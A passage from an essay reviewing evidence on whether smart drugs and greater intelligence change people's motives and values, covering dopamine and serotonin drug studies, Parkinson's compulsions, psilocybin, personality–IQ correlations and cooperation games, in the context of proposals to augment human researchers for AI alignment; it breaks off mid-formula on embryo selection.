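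For each possible action, one set of neurons in the striatum promotes it and another holds it back. If the action turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections that promote it, and if it turns out worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens the connections that hold it back. Over time, the first set comes to represent the action's benefits and the second its costs. The next time the person has to choose, a high level of dopamine makes the first set more responsive and the second less responsive, which gives the benefits more weight and the costs less.

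Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hard task pays $2 more than an easy one, but the extra effort bothers a person as much as losing $2.50. She chooses the easy task, because the hard one is worth 50 cents less to her. If a drug makes her weigh benefits 20 percent more and effort 20 percent less, the hard task becomes worth 40 cents more than the easy one (1.2 × $2 − 0.8 × $2.50). She now chooses the hard task and may get more done, although she is no better at it than before.

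Noradrenaline keeps people awake and alert, and also seems to affect how much physical effort they choose to make. Stimulants raise both noradrenaline and dopamine, so researchers often can't tell which one caused an effect.

Serotonin helps people hold back when they expect something bad to happen. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes experiments in which researchers modestly lowered people's serotonin, and the prospect of a bad outcome no longer made them hold back. This restraint is part of self-control, which psychologists count as a thinking skill, and it may also help stop people from hurting each other.

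Surgeons can sometimes measure dopamine and serotonin directly. In *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, patients who were awake during brain surgery for Parkinson's disease played the ultimatum game, accepting or rejecting offers of money. Their dopamine tracked changes in the offers from one round to the next, while their serotonin tracked the value of the current offer. When they played against people rather than a computer, they rejected more offers and their dopamine was higher overall. Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system, so the details may differ in healthy people.

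### Paying people to think hard

If stimulants change how people weigh costs and benefits, they should change both which tasks people agree to do and how well they do them. Brown University's *With Ritalin and similar medications, the brain focuses on benefits* (2020) describes an experiment on 50 healthy adults aged 18 to 43. The researchers scanned each person's brain to estimate how quickly the striatum made dopamine, then offered choices between difficult memory tasks for more money and easier ones for less. Each person chose once on each of a placebo, methylphenidate and a low dose of sulpiride, an antipsychotic that is thought to raise dopamine at such doses.

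*Dopamine promotes cognitive effort by biasing the benefits versus costs* (2020) found that methylphenidate made people more willing to take hard tasks, especially if their brains made dopamine slowly. The researchers also tracked where people looked while deciding, and found that the benefits of an offer influenced people's choices more when they had taken the drug. Michael Frank, one of the researchers, said this effect was separate from any change in ability.

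The drug modestly changed how people made trade-offs, mostly affecting close decisions. Westbrook and colleagues report that the effect was clearest when people found the two offers almost equally attractive.

Their second experiment offered a choice between demanding work for more money and free time for less. Methylphenidate again made people choose more work, but this time its effect was greatest in people who made dopamine quickly. The researchers suggest that different parts of the striatum handle different trade-offs, though they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They may be right, and if so, one brain scan would not predict how a drug will change someone's motives in general.

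The evidence for sulpiride is weaker. Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020), in *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*, gave 203 healthy men either sulpiride or a placebo. They had announced in advance that they expected the drug to make the men work harder for rewards, but the result went against this prediction. A related 2014 study of 14 people reported that the promise of a reward improved self-control in those who made little dopamine and worsened it in those who made a lot. Hofmans, van den Bosch and colleagues (2020), in *The cognitive effects of a promised bonus*, tested 44 new people and found no such dependence on dopamine.

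*Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured learning and the dislike of effort in the same 100 people. Participants learned by trial and error which of three buttons went with each picture. With only two pictures, they could simply remember the answers, but with five they had to rely more on slow practice. Methylphenidate made their answers more accurate, apparently by helping them learn more from each success. The same dose also weakened their tendency to learn, without being aware of it, to avoid the more demanding tasks.

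Sulpiride made people less accurate in that experiment, but in a 2020 study it made some people more willing to do mental work. If both results are right, a drug can make someone more willing to do such work while making her worse at it.

### More awake and more interested

*Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans of 5,795 children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The scans measured which regions' activity rose and fell together while the children rested. The children on stimulants differed most from the others in regions that reflect how awake a person is, followed by regions involved in anticipating rewards. Kay and colleagues found no significant difference in the attention networks, which many people assume stimulants strengthen, although their study had a 95 percent chance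 of detecting a difference of the size they were looking for.

The pattern in children who took stimulants looked much like that in children who slept longer. Stimulants also seemed to cancel the effect of too little sleep on school grades. Among children who slept enough and had no attention disorder, those who took a stimulant did not get better grades or higher test scores, but they reacted about a tenth of a second faster on a memory task.

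Because doctors and parents had decided which children took stimulants, the researchers also scanned five healthy adults with and without 40 mg of methylphenidate, and found the same main differences. Five people is very few, but each spent about three hours in the scanner, which makes the measurements unusually reliable.

Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull tasks seem more rewarding, so that a child doing maths homework is less inclined to look for something better to do. Their scans do not show this directly, because nobody asked the children what they wanted. But the suggestion is consistent with the experiments on paid mental work and with earlier research. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* describes that research, in which students rated dull maths exercises as more interesting because of methylphenidate.

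Other scans fit this pattern less well. In *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal*, methamphetamine, a related stimulant, changed brain networks linked to attention and arousal, but not one linked to how pleasant or unpleasant things feel. The attention and arousal networks overlapped considerably, so part of the disagreement may be about what to call them.

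If Kay and colleagues are right, changing motivation is one of the main ways stimulants improve performance, rather than a side effect. A stimulant modified to leave motivation unchanged might therefore lose much of its benefit.

Many users would welcome this change. If a researcher wants to solve the alignment problem but can't face another day of checking proofs, a pill that makes the proofs bearable brings her closer to her goal. She would have endorsed the change beforehand, so it is not value drift. Stimulants probably do less for someone who already finds her work absorbing, since Kay and colleagues say the drugs help little with tasks that people enjoy for their own sake.

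However, the drug's effect isn't limited to the task she ought to be doing. Andrew Westbrook, who led the 2020 experiment, warned that if someone already has plenty of dopamine and takes more, "every decision seems like it has benefit", according to Brown University. He said such people might act in ways that conflict with their own goals. She might, for example, work all night on a side issue, or gamble. Responses also vary widely between people, which is why *Striatal dopamine dissociates methylphenidate effects on value-based versus surprise-based reversal learning* urges caution about using stimulants to improve thinking.

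### Tolcapone, memory and risk

Tolcapone is a better test of whether a drug can improve thinking without changing motives, because it acts mainly on the prefrontal cortex and less on the striatum. It blocks COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine. Doctors prescribe it to some people with Parkinson's disease, but it can cause fatal liver damage, so it would be a poor choice for healthy people even if it worked well.

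In *Tolcapone improves cognition and cortical information processing in normal human subjects* (2007), Apud, Mattay and colleagues gave 47 healthy volunteers tolcapone and a placebo at different times. The volunteers did better on tests of planning and mental control when they took tolcapone. The drug's effect on memory for words depended on which version of the COMT gene a person had inherited. People with two copies of the "Val" version have a faster enzyme, which leaves them with less dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. As the inverted U predicts, their memory for words improved on tolcapone, while that of people with two copies of the slower "Met" version got worse.

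*COMT Val(158)Met genotype determines the direction of cognitive effects* (Farrell, Tunbridge and colleagues) is one of the few studies to test both memory and attitudes to risk. Sixty-seven men took one dose of tolcapone or a placebo, then did a working-memory test and a gambling task. About half the men had two Val copies of the COMT gene and half had two Met copies.

| Version of the gene | Working memory on tolcapone | Risk-taking on tolcapone |
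|---|---|---|
| Two Val copies | Better | More cautious |
| Two Met copies | Worse | Less cautious |

Thinking and attitudes to risk changed together in both groups. The Val men might welcome both changes, but a project that gave everyone the same pill would make some of its researchers more willing to gamble and worsen their memories, which is a bad combination in people building something they can't test safely.

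The experiment does not show whether better memory made the Val men cautious or whether dopamine changed memory and caution separately. It was also small, with about 17 men in each of its four groups, and single-gene findings from small samples have often failed to replicate.

Tolcapone also changed how people shared money. Sáez, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, had 35 healthy people play a version of the dictator game once on tolcapone and once on a placebo. Each player divided tokens with a stranger, but a token could be worth more to one of them than to the other, which separates generosity from a preference for equality. For example, if a player has 12 tokens, each worth $1 to her and $3 to the stranger, giving away six leaves her with $6 and the stranger with $18, while giving away three leaves both with $9.

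The average gap between the two players' payments fell from $87 on the placebo to $80 on tolcapone, while the average gift stayed about the same ($48 on the placebo and $46 on tolcapone). Sáez and colleagues calculated how much each dollar of inequality reduced a player's satisfaction. On the placebo, being a dollar ahead of the stranger bothered players as much as losing 39 cents, and being a dollar behind bothered them as much as losing 20 cents. On tolcapone, these amounts rose to 49 cents and 37 cents.

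The drug made people more egalitarian without making them kinder. In the rounds where the stranger ended up ahead, the stranger's lead fell from $131 to $75, so players had become less willing to let a stranger do much better than they did. Someone who cares about equality would call this an improvement, but it might not seem like one to someone who cares about the total good done.

The drug's effect was also small compared with the differences between people. A player's average gap on the placebo predicted 94 percent of the variation in the gaps on tolcapone, so the people who shared most unequally on the placebo nearly always did so on the drug too. Unlike the changes in memory and risk-taking, the change in sharing did not depend on which version of the gene people had.

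### The price of hurting a stranger

Serotonin drugs can change healthy people's moral choices. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett, Clark and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin. According to NEJM Clinician, the 24 volunteers also took a placebo and atomoxetine, which raises noradrenaline, on other occasions. On citalopram they rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Rejecting an offer punishes the other player by costing them money, so Crockett and colleagues concluded that the drug had made people more reluctant to cause harm. The effect was stronger in people who scored high on empathy.

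People can reject an offer for several reasons, so a later experiment tested choices about harm more directly. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, asked people to choose between different amounts of money and different numbers of mildly painful electric shocks. The chooser always got the money, but the shocks went to the chooser in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others. Each participant made 172 choices, and at the end the computer picked one and carried it out.

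The researchers described each person's choices with a number, *κ*, between 0 and 1. Apart from a correction for how people treat losses, an option was worth

(1 − *κ*) × extra money − *κ* × extra shocks

Someone with a *κ* of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. Setting the expression to zero gives *κ* / (1 − *κ*), the smallest payment at which someone would accept one more shock. With money in pounds, this is 35p per shock for a *κ* of 0.26 and 60p for a *κ* of 0.375.

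Of 89 participants in the first study, some took citalopram and the others a placebo. Citalopram nearly doubled the price.

| | Shock to oneself | Shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

People on placebo wanted more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by a similar proportion, so it made people care more about pain, or less about money, but not more altruistic in the sense of putting others first. It did not change how much a shock hurt.

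Citalopram is not a smart drug, but the result shows that one ordinary pill can greatly change how somebody makes a moral trade-off, even when they feel much the same as usual.

Another 86 people took either a placebo or levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine. Those on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks in total than those on placebo, and they no longer demanded significantly more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. This evidence is much weaker, because an effect this large would arise by chance about one time in 25 if levodopa did nothing, and a direct comparison did not show that the two drugs differed in how they affected people's weighing of others' pain against their own.

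Other dopamine drugs have had mixed effects on generosity in experiments. Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women*, tested pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, which imitates dopamine at the brain's receptors. *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* reports that women who took it shared less money with people close to them but more with distant ones. The same review describes a trial of amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors. Women on amisulpride shared less with people close to them, while men shared more.

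Either the effect of dopamine on sharing depends on the drug, the person's sex and who receives the money, or some of these results are flukes. Flukes are at least as likely, because dividing a small sample by sex and by closeness to the recipient creates several chances for a false positive. Either way, no one could predict from this evidence whether a new dopamine drug would make its users more generous.

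Some changes in moral behavior may come from changes in belief. In *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, participants received fair or unfair shares of money and judged why the other player had divided it that way. After taking haloperidol, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine, they were less inclined to think that an unfair player meant to harm them. Someone on the drug might therefore treat the other player more kindly even though her goals had not changed.

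### Compulsions in people with Parkinson's disease

The best evidence that a dopamine drug can change what people pursue in ordinary life comes from patients with Parkinson's disease, which kills the cells that supply dopamine to the striatum. Dopamine agonists help these patients move, but they also cause some of them to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

In 2010, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported that among 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada, 17.1 percent of those taking an agonist had an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of those who were not. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same rates in Luxembourg, with 15.4 percent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 percent of 217 others affected. The disorders became more common among agonist users over two years. If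 the drugs caused the whole difference in Luxembourg, they caused a disorder in about one user in twelve.

Doctors chose who got the agonists, so these comparisons are less reliable than a randomised trial. But in *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, the risk rose with the dose, as expected if the drugs were responsible. Personality does not easily explain the compulsions. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* notes that doctors usually describe people with Parkinson's disease as cautious, punctual and rigid. Pathological gambling affects 0.9 to 2.5 percent of the general public at some point in life, and studies have put the figure for patients at 1.7 to 6.1 percent.

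A retired accountant who starts betting his savings may still want, when he thinks about it, to leave the money to his children. His considered preferences have then survived, but something else controls much of what he does, and his children could lose the money even though he still cares about them. This is still value drift, since he would not have endorsed wanting to gamble so much.

Dopamine agonists are a poor model for smart drugs in some ways. An agonist stimulates dopamine receptors whether or not the brain has released any dopamine, while methylphenidate prolongs the effect of dopamine the brain has already released. Patients with Parkinson's disease have also lost dopamine unevenly, so a dose that is right for movement may be far too high for the brain's reward areas. The disease doesn't fully explain the compulsions that some patients develop on agonists, though. Martins, Faria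 and colleagues (2021) point out in *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists* that some patients who take the drugs for restless legs or certain pituitary tumours develop compulsions too.

A single-dose trial might not reveal this problem. Even if 20 people took an agonist for months, a rate of one in twelve would mean that only one or two developed a compulsion.

### Psilocybin and openness

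Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, may change personality in ways that last long after the drug has left the body. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues analysed data from 52 healthy people who had taken it. Those who had a mystical experience became more open, meaning more curious, imaginative and receptive to new ideas, and remained so over a year later. Adults' personalities usually change slowly, so the finding attracted a lot of attention.

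Later evidence has been mixed. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* notes that one of the original trials found no significant change by itself, and that a later placebo-controlled trial by the same group found no increase in openness after a month but did find one in conscientiousness. The volunteers were also unusual. According to *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects*, all the participants in one early study took part in religious or spiritual activities, and the staff had told them to expect greater insight. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*, a review that also covers MacLean's result, describes a controlled study of 16 healthy people that found no change in personality a year after LSD.

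Trials in people with depression raise another doubt. In a randomised trial summarised in *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, openness rose by 0.23 points after psilocybin and by 0.28 points on escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Recovery from depression or the therapy patients received could explain both increases. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* found no link between how profound patients' experiences were and how much their openness changed, which is hard to reconcile with MacLean's explanation.

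Psilocybin may therefore cause a lasting change in openness in some people, but probably not as reliably as the first result suggested. Openness is more a style of thinking than a goal, but a more open researcher might take seriously an argument she would once have dismissed and change her goals as a result, for better or worse depending on the argument.

### When the drug wears off

A proponent of smart drugs could reasonably reply that most of these shifts are small and temporary. Kay and colleagues found some evidence for this in 76 children who had a prescription for a stimulant but had not taken it on the day of their brain scan. Their brains showed no significant difference from those of children who did not take stimulants at all. Even the compulsions that agonists cause seem to fade when patients stop taking them. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a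 European survey, most of these behaviors were less common in people who had stopped taking agonists than in those still on them.

Experience with long-term use is also fairly reassuring. Kay and colleagues estimate that about 6 percent of Americans use prescription stimulants, many of them for years. If these drugs regularly made people abandon their families or principles, someone would probably have noticed.

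The reply is right that a dose of methylphenidate does not turn someone into a different person. But 76 children are too few to rule out a small lasting difference, and a scan of a resting brain does not measure values. Doctors and families can also take a long time to recognise a change in motives. Levodopa came into use in the late 1960s and the first agonists in the 1970s, but the first report connecting Parkinson's treatment with pathological gambling appeared in 2000, according to *The role of dopamine in risk taking*, though the agonists that doctors most often blame reached the market only in 1997. A slight decline in caution or kindness is much harder to notice than lost savings.

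A drug that wears off in the evening would still affect the decisions of a researcher who took it every morning, so she would need to review the most important ones on a day when she hadn't taken it.

It is hard to say how far a drug's benefits can be separated from its effects on motives, because few studies have measured both in the same people. Apud and colleagues tested thinking on tolcapone, and Sáez and colleagues tested fairness on the same drug, but with different volunteers. Farrell and colleagues measured memory and risk-taking together after one dose, and Westbrook and colleagues did the same for learning and the dislike of effort in 2025. None of these experiments shows whether the people whose thinking improves most are also those whose motives change most. If they are, choosing the researchers who respond best to a drug would also mean choosing those whose goals it is most likely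 to change.

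## Whether more intelligent people want different things

Even a method with no side effects could change people's goals if greater intelligence itself changes what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares assume it doesn't when they call humans "pre-aligned". Psychologists can test this assumption over the ordinary range of ability, because they have long given intelligence tests and personality questionnaires to the same people.

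### Clever people are about as kind as anyone else

*Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) combined 272 samples totalling 162,636 people. The correlations below show how many standard deviations a trait's average score changes for each standard deviation of intelligence. Some traits appear twice because researchers use several rival questionnaires.

| Trait | People tested | Correlation with intelligence |
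|---|---|---|
| Openness (curiosity, interest in ideas and art) | 112,737 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism (anxiety, anger, low mood) | 116,515 | −0.08 |
| Agreeableness (kindness, trust, cooperation) | 109,984 | 0.00 |
| Honesty–humility (sincerity, fairness, lack of greed) | 32,165 | 0.02 |
| Altruism, NEO questionnaire | 28,635 | −0.07 |
| Altruism, HEXACO questionnaire | 29,659 | −0.01 |
| Compassion, Big Five Aspect Scales | 3,044 | 0.10 |
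| Compassion, Big Five Inventory–2 | 1,477 | 0.01 |

Intelligent people are more curious than others and slightly calmer, but no more or less agreeable. They score as a little kinder or a little less kind, depending on the questionnaire. People with an IQ of 145 would average 0.2 standard deviations below the typical person in altruism on the NEO, but 0.3 above in compassion on the Big Five Aspect Scales.

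The NEO result may have more to do with what people have learned than with how well they reason. In studies that measured both, altruism correlated at −0.08 with vocabulary and other acquired knowledge, but only −0.03 with skill at solving unfamiliar problems.

Intelligent people are not unusually ruthless. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which pooled 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The one exception was that more intelligent people tended to score slightly lower on the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive, antisocial behavior.

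In *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability*, Stanek and Ones (2023) surveyed a wider range of traits and abilities and found links that earlier researchers had missed. The psychologist Stewart-Williams writes that their work and that of Anglim and colleagues challenge the old view that intelligence and personality are largely independent. In Anglim and colleagues' data, intelligence is much more strongly correlated with curiosity than with kindness.

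If altruism is unrelated to intelligence, about 5,900 of the 260,000 people with IQs of 160 or more are over two standard deviations above average in altruism, and about as many are over two standard deviations below. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that organisers could find some very smart people who are also very good, but it is no reason to expect that making people smarter will make them kinder.

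The questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves, which is an important weakness. Someone deciding whether she is unusually generous probably compares herself with people she knows. Clever people tend to know other clever people, so the results could understate a real difference between them and everyone else.

### What mathematically gifted children went on to want

Long-term studies of gifted children examine life goals more directly. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) followed up 1,037 men and 613 women about four decades after they scored in the top 1 percent for mathematical reasoning at age 13. By then, 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university and 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies.

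ETH WPF's *Life Paths of Math Fe/male Talents* reports that, among mathematically talented people, the men had stronger preferences for high-impact careers and were willing to work longer hours, while the women put more value on family and community and gave them more time. Highly able people can evidently have very different priorities. But the study had no comparison group of ordinary ability, so it cannot show whether the participants' priorities differed from those of other people their age.

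One of the researchers told the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center that participants had used their abilities to gain resources, which let them choose how to live. Intelligence can change behavior in this way without changing goals. A woman who has always wanted more time with her children may work part-time only once she earns enough to afford it. Similarly, an augmented person who started seeking influence might always have wanted it but had no realistic chance of getting it before.

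### Lead and personality

A correlation between intelligence and a value can arise even if neither causes the other. Well-off parents may give their children both better schooling and particular opinions. A gene or a poison may affect reasoning and temper separately. Such influences can also offset an effect of intelligence, so a correlation of zero does not prove that intelligence has no effect.

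Intelligent children tend to stay in school longer, so if university changes people's values, intelligence may affect values partly through education. In that case, a drug that made a 40-year-old professor smarter would change her values less than the correlation between intelligence and values suggests, because she has already been to university.

Researchers can get closer to causes by studying something that changed people's intelligence for unrelated reasons. Lead lowers children's IQ, and the United States phased it out of petrol after the Clean Air Act of 1970. Schwaba, Bleidorn and colleagues used this phase-out as a natural experiment in *The impact of childhood lead exposure on adult personality* (2021). They combined personality questionnaires from over 1.5 million people with historical measurements of lead in the air for 269 American counties and 37 European nations. Americans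 from counties with more lead were less agreeable and conscientious as adults. Those born after lead began to fall in their county were more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than those born before.

However, people born later also grew up with different technology, culture and access to birth control. *What Are the Effects of Early-Childhood Exposure to Environmental Lead on Personality?* (Fraas, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the American data, adjusting for year of birth so that differences between generations no longer counted as effects of lead. The apparent effects of the phase-out largely disappeared. The new estimates were close to zero and still precise, so a shortage of data does not explain the change. Samuel Gosling, one of the original researchers, co-wrote the reanalysis. The version published in a journal in 2025 reached the same conclusion.

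Lead may still have a small effect on personality. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* used blood samples from children in New Zealand's Dunedin study, which measure each child's exposure much better than county air levels do. Children with more lead in their blood became slightly less agreeable, less conscientious and more neurotic adults. The correlations were about 0.08 and remained after adjustment for social class, the mother's IQ and mental illness in the family.

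Even if lead caused those differences, it probably didn't do so by lowering intelligence. Agreeableness is almost uncorrelated with intelligence in the general population, so losing a few IQ points should barely affect it. Lead more likely damages self-control and reasoning separately. A drug could also change kindness and intelligence separately, in which case the correlation between them in the general population would not predict the drug's effects.

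Fraas and colleagues say their reanalysis does not weaken the evidence that removing lead raised IQ. If the phase-out gave millions of people a few extra IQ points without noticeably changing their personalities, that is mildly reassuring about weak augmentation.

### Siblings and their politics

Intelligence is more strongly correlated with political opinions than with kindness. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, studied over 300 families in Minnesota, some with adopted children. The children took IQ tests at about age 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32. Across all participants, including parents, political views were 0.35 standard deviations further to the left for each additional 15 IQ points.

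Edwards and colleagues then compared siblings, who share parents, a home and a social class. For every 15 IQ points of difference, the more intelligent sibling still tended to be 0.26 standard deviations further left and 0.35 standard deviations less authoritarian. Adjusting for education and income reduced the left-right difference only to 0.23, but made the estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

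Siblings can still differ in friends, illnesses and teachers, so Edwards and colleagues used polygenic scores, which predict intelligence from DNA. Children inherit a random selection of their parents' genes, and upbringing can't affect which ones they get. A child whose polygenic score is above her parents' average has therefore received something like a random boost in intelligence. By this method, a 15-point difference in IQ moved people 0.54 standard deviations to the political left.

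That figure is probably too high. The analysis had only a 40 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3, so a significant result probably exaggerates the effect, as in small drug trials. Some of the genes might also make people more open to new ideas without making them more intelligent. Researchers also build these scores by comparing people from different families. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* reports that about half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes comes from differences between families, such as social advantages, rather than from which genes each child happens to inherit.

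The results suggest that intelligence affects political views, but these mix values with beliefs about facts. One question was whether the country would have many fewer problems if wealth were more equal, which is largely a factual prediction. Another was whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. That is closer to a question about values, though a parent might agree only because she thinks obedient children do better in life.

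The findings on economics are a clue that intelligence does not simply give people new values. Earlier studies had found that more intelligent people were, if anything, slightly more conservative about taxes and spending, with a correlation of 0.07. In Minnesota they were less conservative. Edwards and colleagues point out that a general effect of intelligence on moral tastes should be much the same in every society. They speculate that intelligent people who moved left on social questions during the 2010s also adopted the economic views of their new allies.

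If so, the politics of augmented people would depend partly on who their friends and colleagues were. The more consistent finding, that intelligent people are less authoritarian, matters for supervising a team of augmented researchers. Researchers with less respect for authority might be quicker to question a foolish order but also harder to stop.

### Cooperation as a skill

Games played for money give a different kind of evidence. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested 792 people in Britain. In the main experiment, the researchers put people with high scores on Raven's matrices in one group and people with low scores in another, without telling them why. Members of each group then played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs. Each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only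 one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player earned 12.

After each round, a pair had a 75 percent chance of playing again, so pairs played four rounds on average. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until somebody defects, and then defects every time. Always cooperating earns an average of 4 × 48 = 192 points, while always defecting earns an average of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. A player who always defects therefore earns two more points in the first round but averages 67 fewer over the whole game.

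The two groups began by cooperating equally often. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent. It would be easy to conclude that intelligent people are nicer, but the rest of the evidence points to skill:

- When the researchers asked about motives, the groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.
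- When the chance of another round fell to 50 percent, which makes cooperation less rewarding and riskier, both groups cooperated little, except in one session of high scorers.
- In a game where nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, the groups did equally well.
- Low scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated, which Proto and colleagues compare to a known kind of lapse in which people forget to apply a rule they understand.

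Grouping people by agreeableness instead of intelligence raised cooperation only temporarily, so in this setting skill at the game mattered more to long-run cooperation than kindness did.

Intelligent people also tend to be more patient, according to research that Edwards and colleagues cite. Someone who becomes more patient may still want the same things, even if her goals seem to have changed because she now gives up smaller rewards to wait for larger ones. Ordinary patience probably mattered little in the cooperation experiment, because a whole session lasted 45 minutes.

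A trust game shows motives more clearly because players meet only once and have no future earnings to protect. One player decides how much money to send, and the other decides how much to give back. Proto and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment by Burks and others in which people with higher IQs sent more. As the second player, they returned more than others did when their partner had sent a lot, and less when their partner had sent little. They seem to have cared more about treating partners as their partners had treated them, which is fair but can be unkind.

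### When people know who is smarter

The players in Proto and colleagues' experiment did not know one another's test scores, but augmented researchers would know that they were smarter than almost everyone they dealt with. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of such knowledge on 430 people in Germany, 100 of whom played the same prisoner's dilemma. Some players saw their own score and their partner's approximate score, while others saw neither.

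When players could see the scores, the odds that the higher scorer in a pair would open by cooperating fell by almost 80 percent, a drop of about 12 percentage points in probability. The wider the gap in scores, the less the higher scorers cooperated. Their partners earned less as a result, while the higher scorers earned about the same.

In another game, two players both did better if they agreed on an outcome, but each preferred a different one. Players who knew they had scored higher than their partner pushed more often for their preferred outcome. Showing players the scores significantly disrupted agreement, but the effect was no longer significant when the researchers made the outcomes more unequal, which gave the lower scorer more reason to resist.

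Lambrecht and colleagues think the higher scorers trusted their partners less, perhaps because they doubted that the partners understood the game. Such a loss of trust doesn't require a change in goals. A researcher at +7 could care about ordinary people as much as before and still stop cooperating with them because she no longer trusted their judgement. This could be as bad for the people she dealt with as if she had stopped caring about them.

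### Beyond the people anyone has tested

None of this research includes people as intelligent as the proposal requires. If Anglim and colleagues' 162,636 participants were a random sample of humanity, about 220 of them would have IQs of 145 or more, and about five would have 160 or more. The chance of including even one person at 175, five standard deviations above the mean, would be only about one in 20. Many of the participants were students, so the true numbers may be somewhat higher. But most tests lack questions hard enough to measure IQs anywhere near that level, so nobody could tell which participants they were.

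The best argument for expecting very intelligent people to have ordinary motives is that the relationship between personality and intelligence stays roughly linear as intelligence rises. Anglim and colleagues looked for curved relationships and found little sign of them. Comparisons with gifted people also fit a straight line fairly well. People with IQs over 130 average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.17 between intelligence and openness predicts that they will be 0.41 standard deviations more open than other people. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* cites a meta-analysis that found a difference of 0.47.

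Extending the lines to +5 standard deviations in intelligence gives modest changes. People at that level would average 0.35 standard deviations below the mean in altruism on the NEO, or 0.5 above it in compassion on the Big Five Aspect Scales. At +7, they would average 0.5 below or 0.7 above. If these predictions are roughly right, individual differences would matter far more than the average effect of intelligence, and organisers could select people for kindness much as they can now.

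The argument against extrapolating from ordinary people is that the trend could change sharply at higher intelligence without showing up in the data. Suppose that altruism does not depend on intelligence up to four standard deviations above the mean (+4), but falls by half a standard deviation for each additional standard deviation of intelligence. The five or so participants above +4 would average only about 0.1 standard deviations less altruism than everyone else, too small a difference to detect in five people. Yet people at +7 would average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean in altruism. About 1 in 15 of them would be more than three standard deviations below it, compared with 1 in 740 people today.

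The relationship between intelligence and what people want might change at very high levels of intelligence. Someone might need to be extraordinarily intelligent to understand an argument that would overturn her view of what a person is, or to discover that she could take power without getting caught. Ordinary people would never face either situation, so their behavior is weak evidence of what they would do in it.

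Very intelligent people today also differ from augmented people because they grew up with their abilities, among parents and teachers who could still correct them. Most of them also depend on other people's goodwill. An adult who gained 50 IQ points in a year would have to adjust to a much more sudden change. None of the studies here raised anyone's intelligence and then measured the same person's values, and even the sibling comparisons are between two people who had always differed.

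Better data could narrow the gap a little. In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues (2006) followed 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 percent on tests before age 13, or about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean. They compared their careers and creative work with those of 586 graduate students. A similar study could compare the generosity or honesty of such high scorers with that of ordinary people.

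A study of people at +5 would need about 200 of them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations from a well-measured population average. More than enough people at +5 are probably alive, but no existing test can reliably identify them. Probably nobody alive is at +7, so the first evidence about how people at that level behave would have to come from people augmented to reach it.

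## How much genes, implants and brain emulation could add, and what they might change

Drugs add a few IQ points at most, so getting people to +7 would take a stronger method. Benson-Tilsen reviewed the candidates in his October 2024 essay *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. It opens with a summary table, but he says repeatedly that he made up the numbers in it. The essay's explanations of how each method would work and what could go wrong are more useful.

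### Choosing among embryos

An IVF cycle typically produces about five viable embryos. A laboratory can take a few cells from each one, read their DNA and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. On average, this adds

*m* × √(*R*² / 2) × 15

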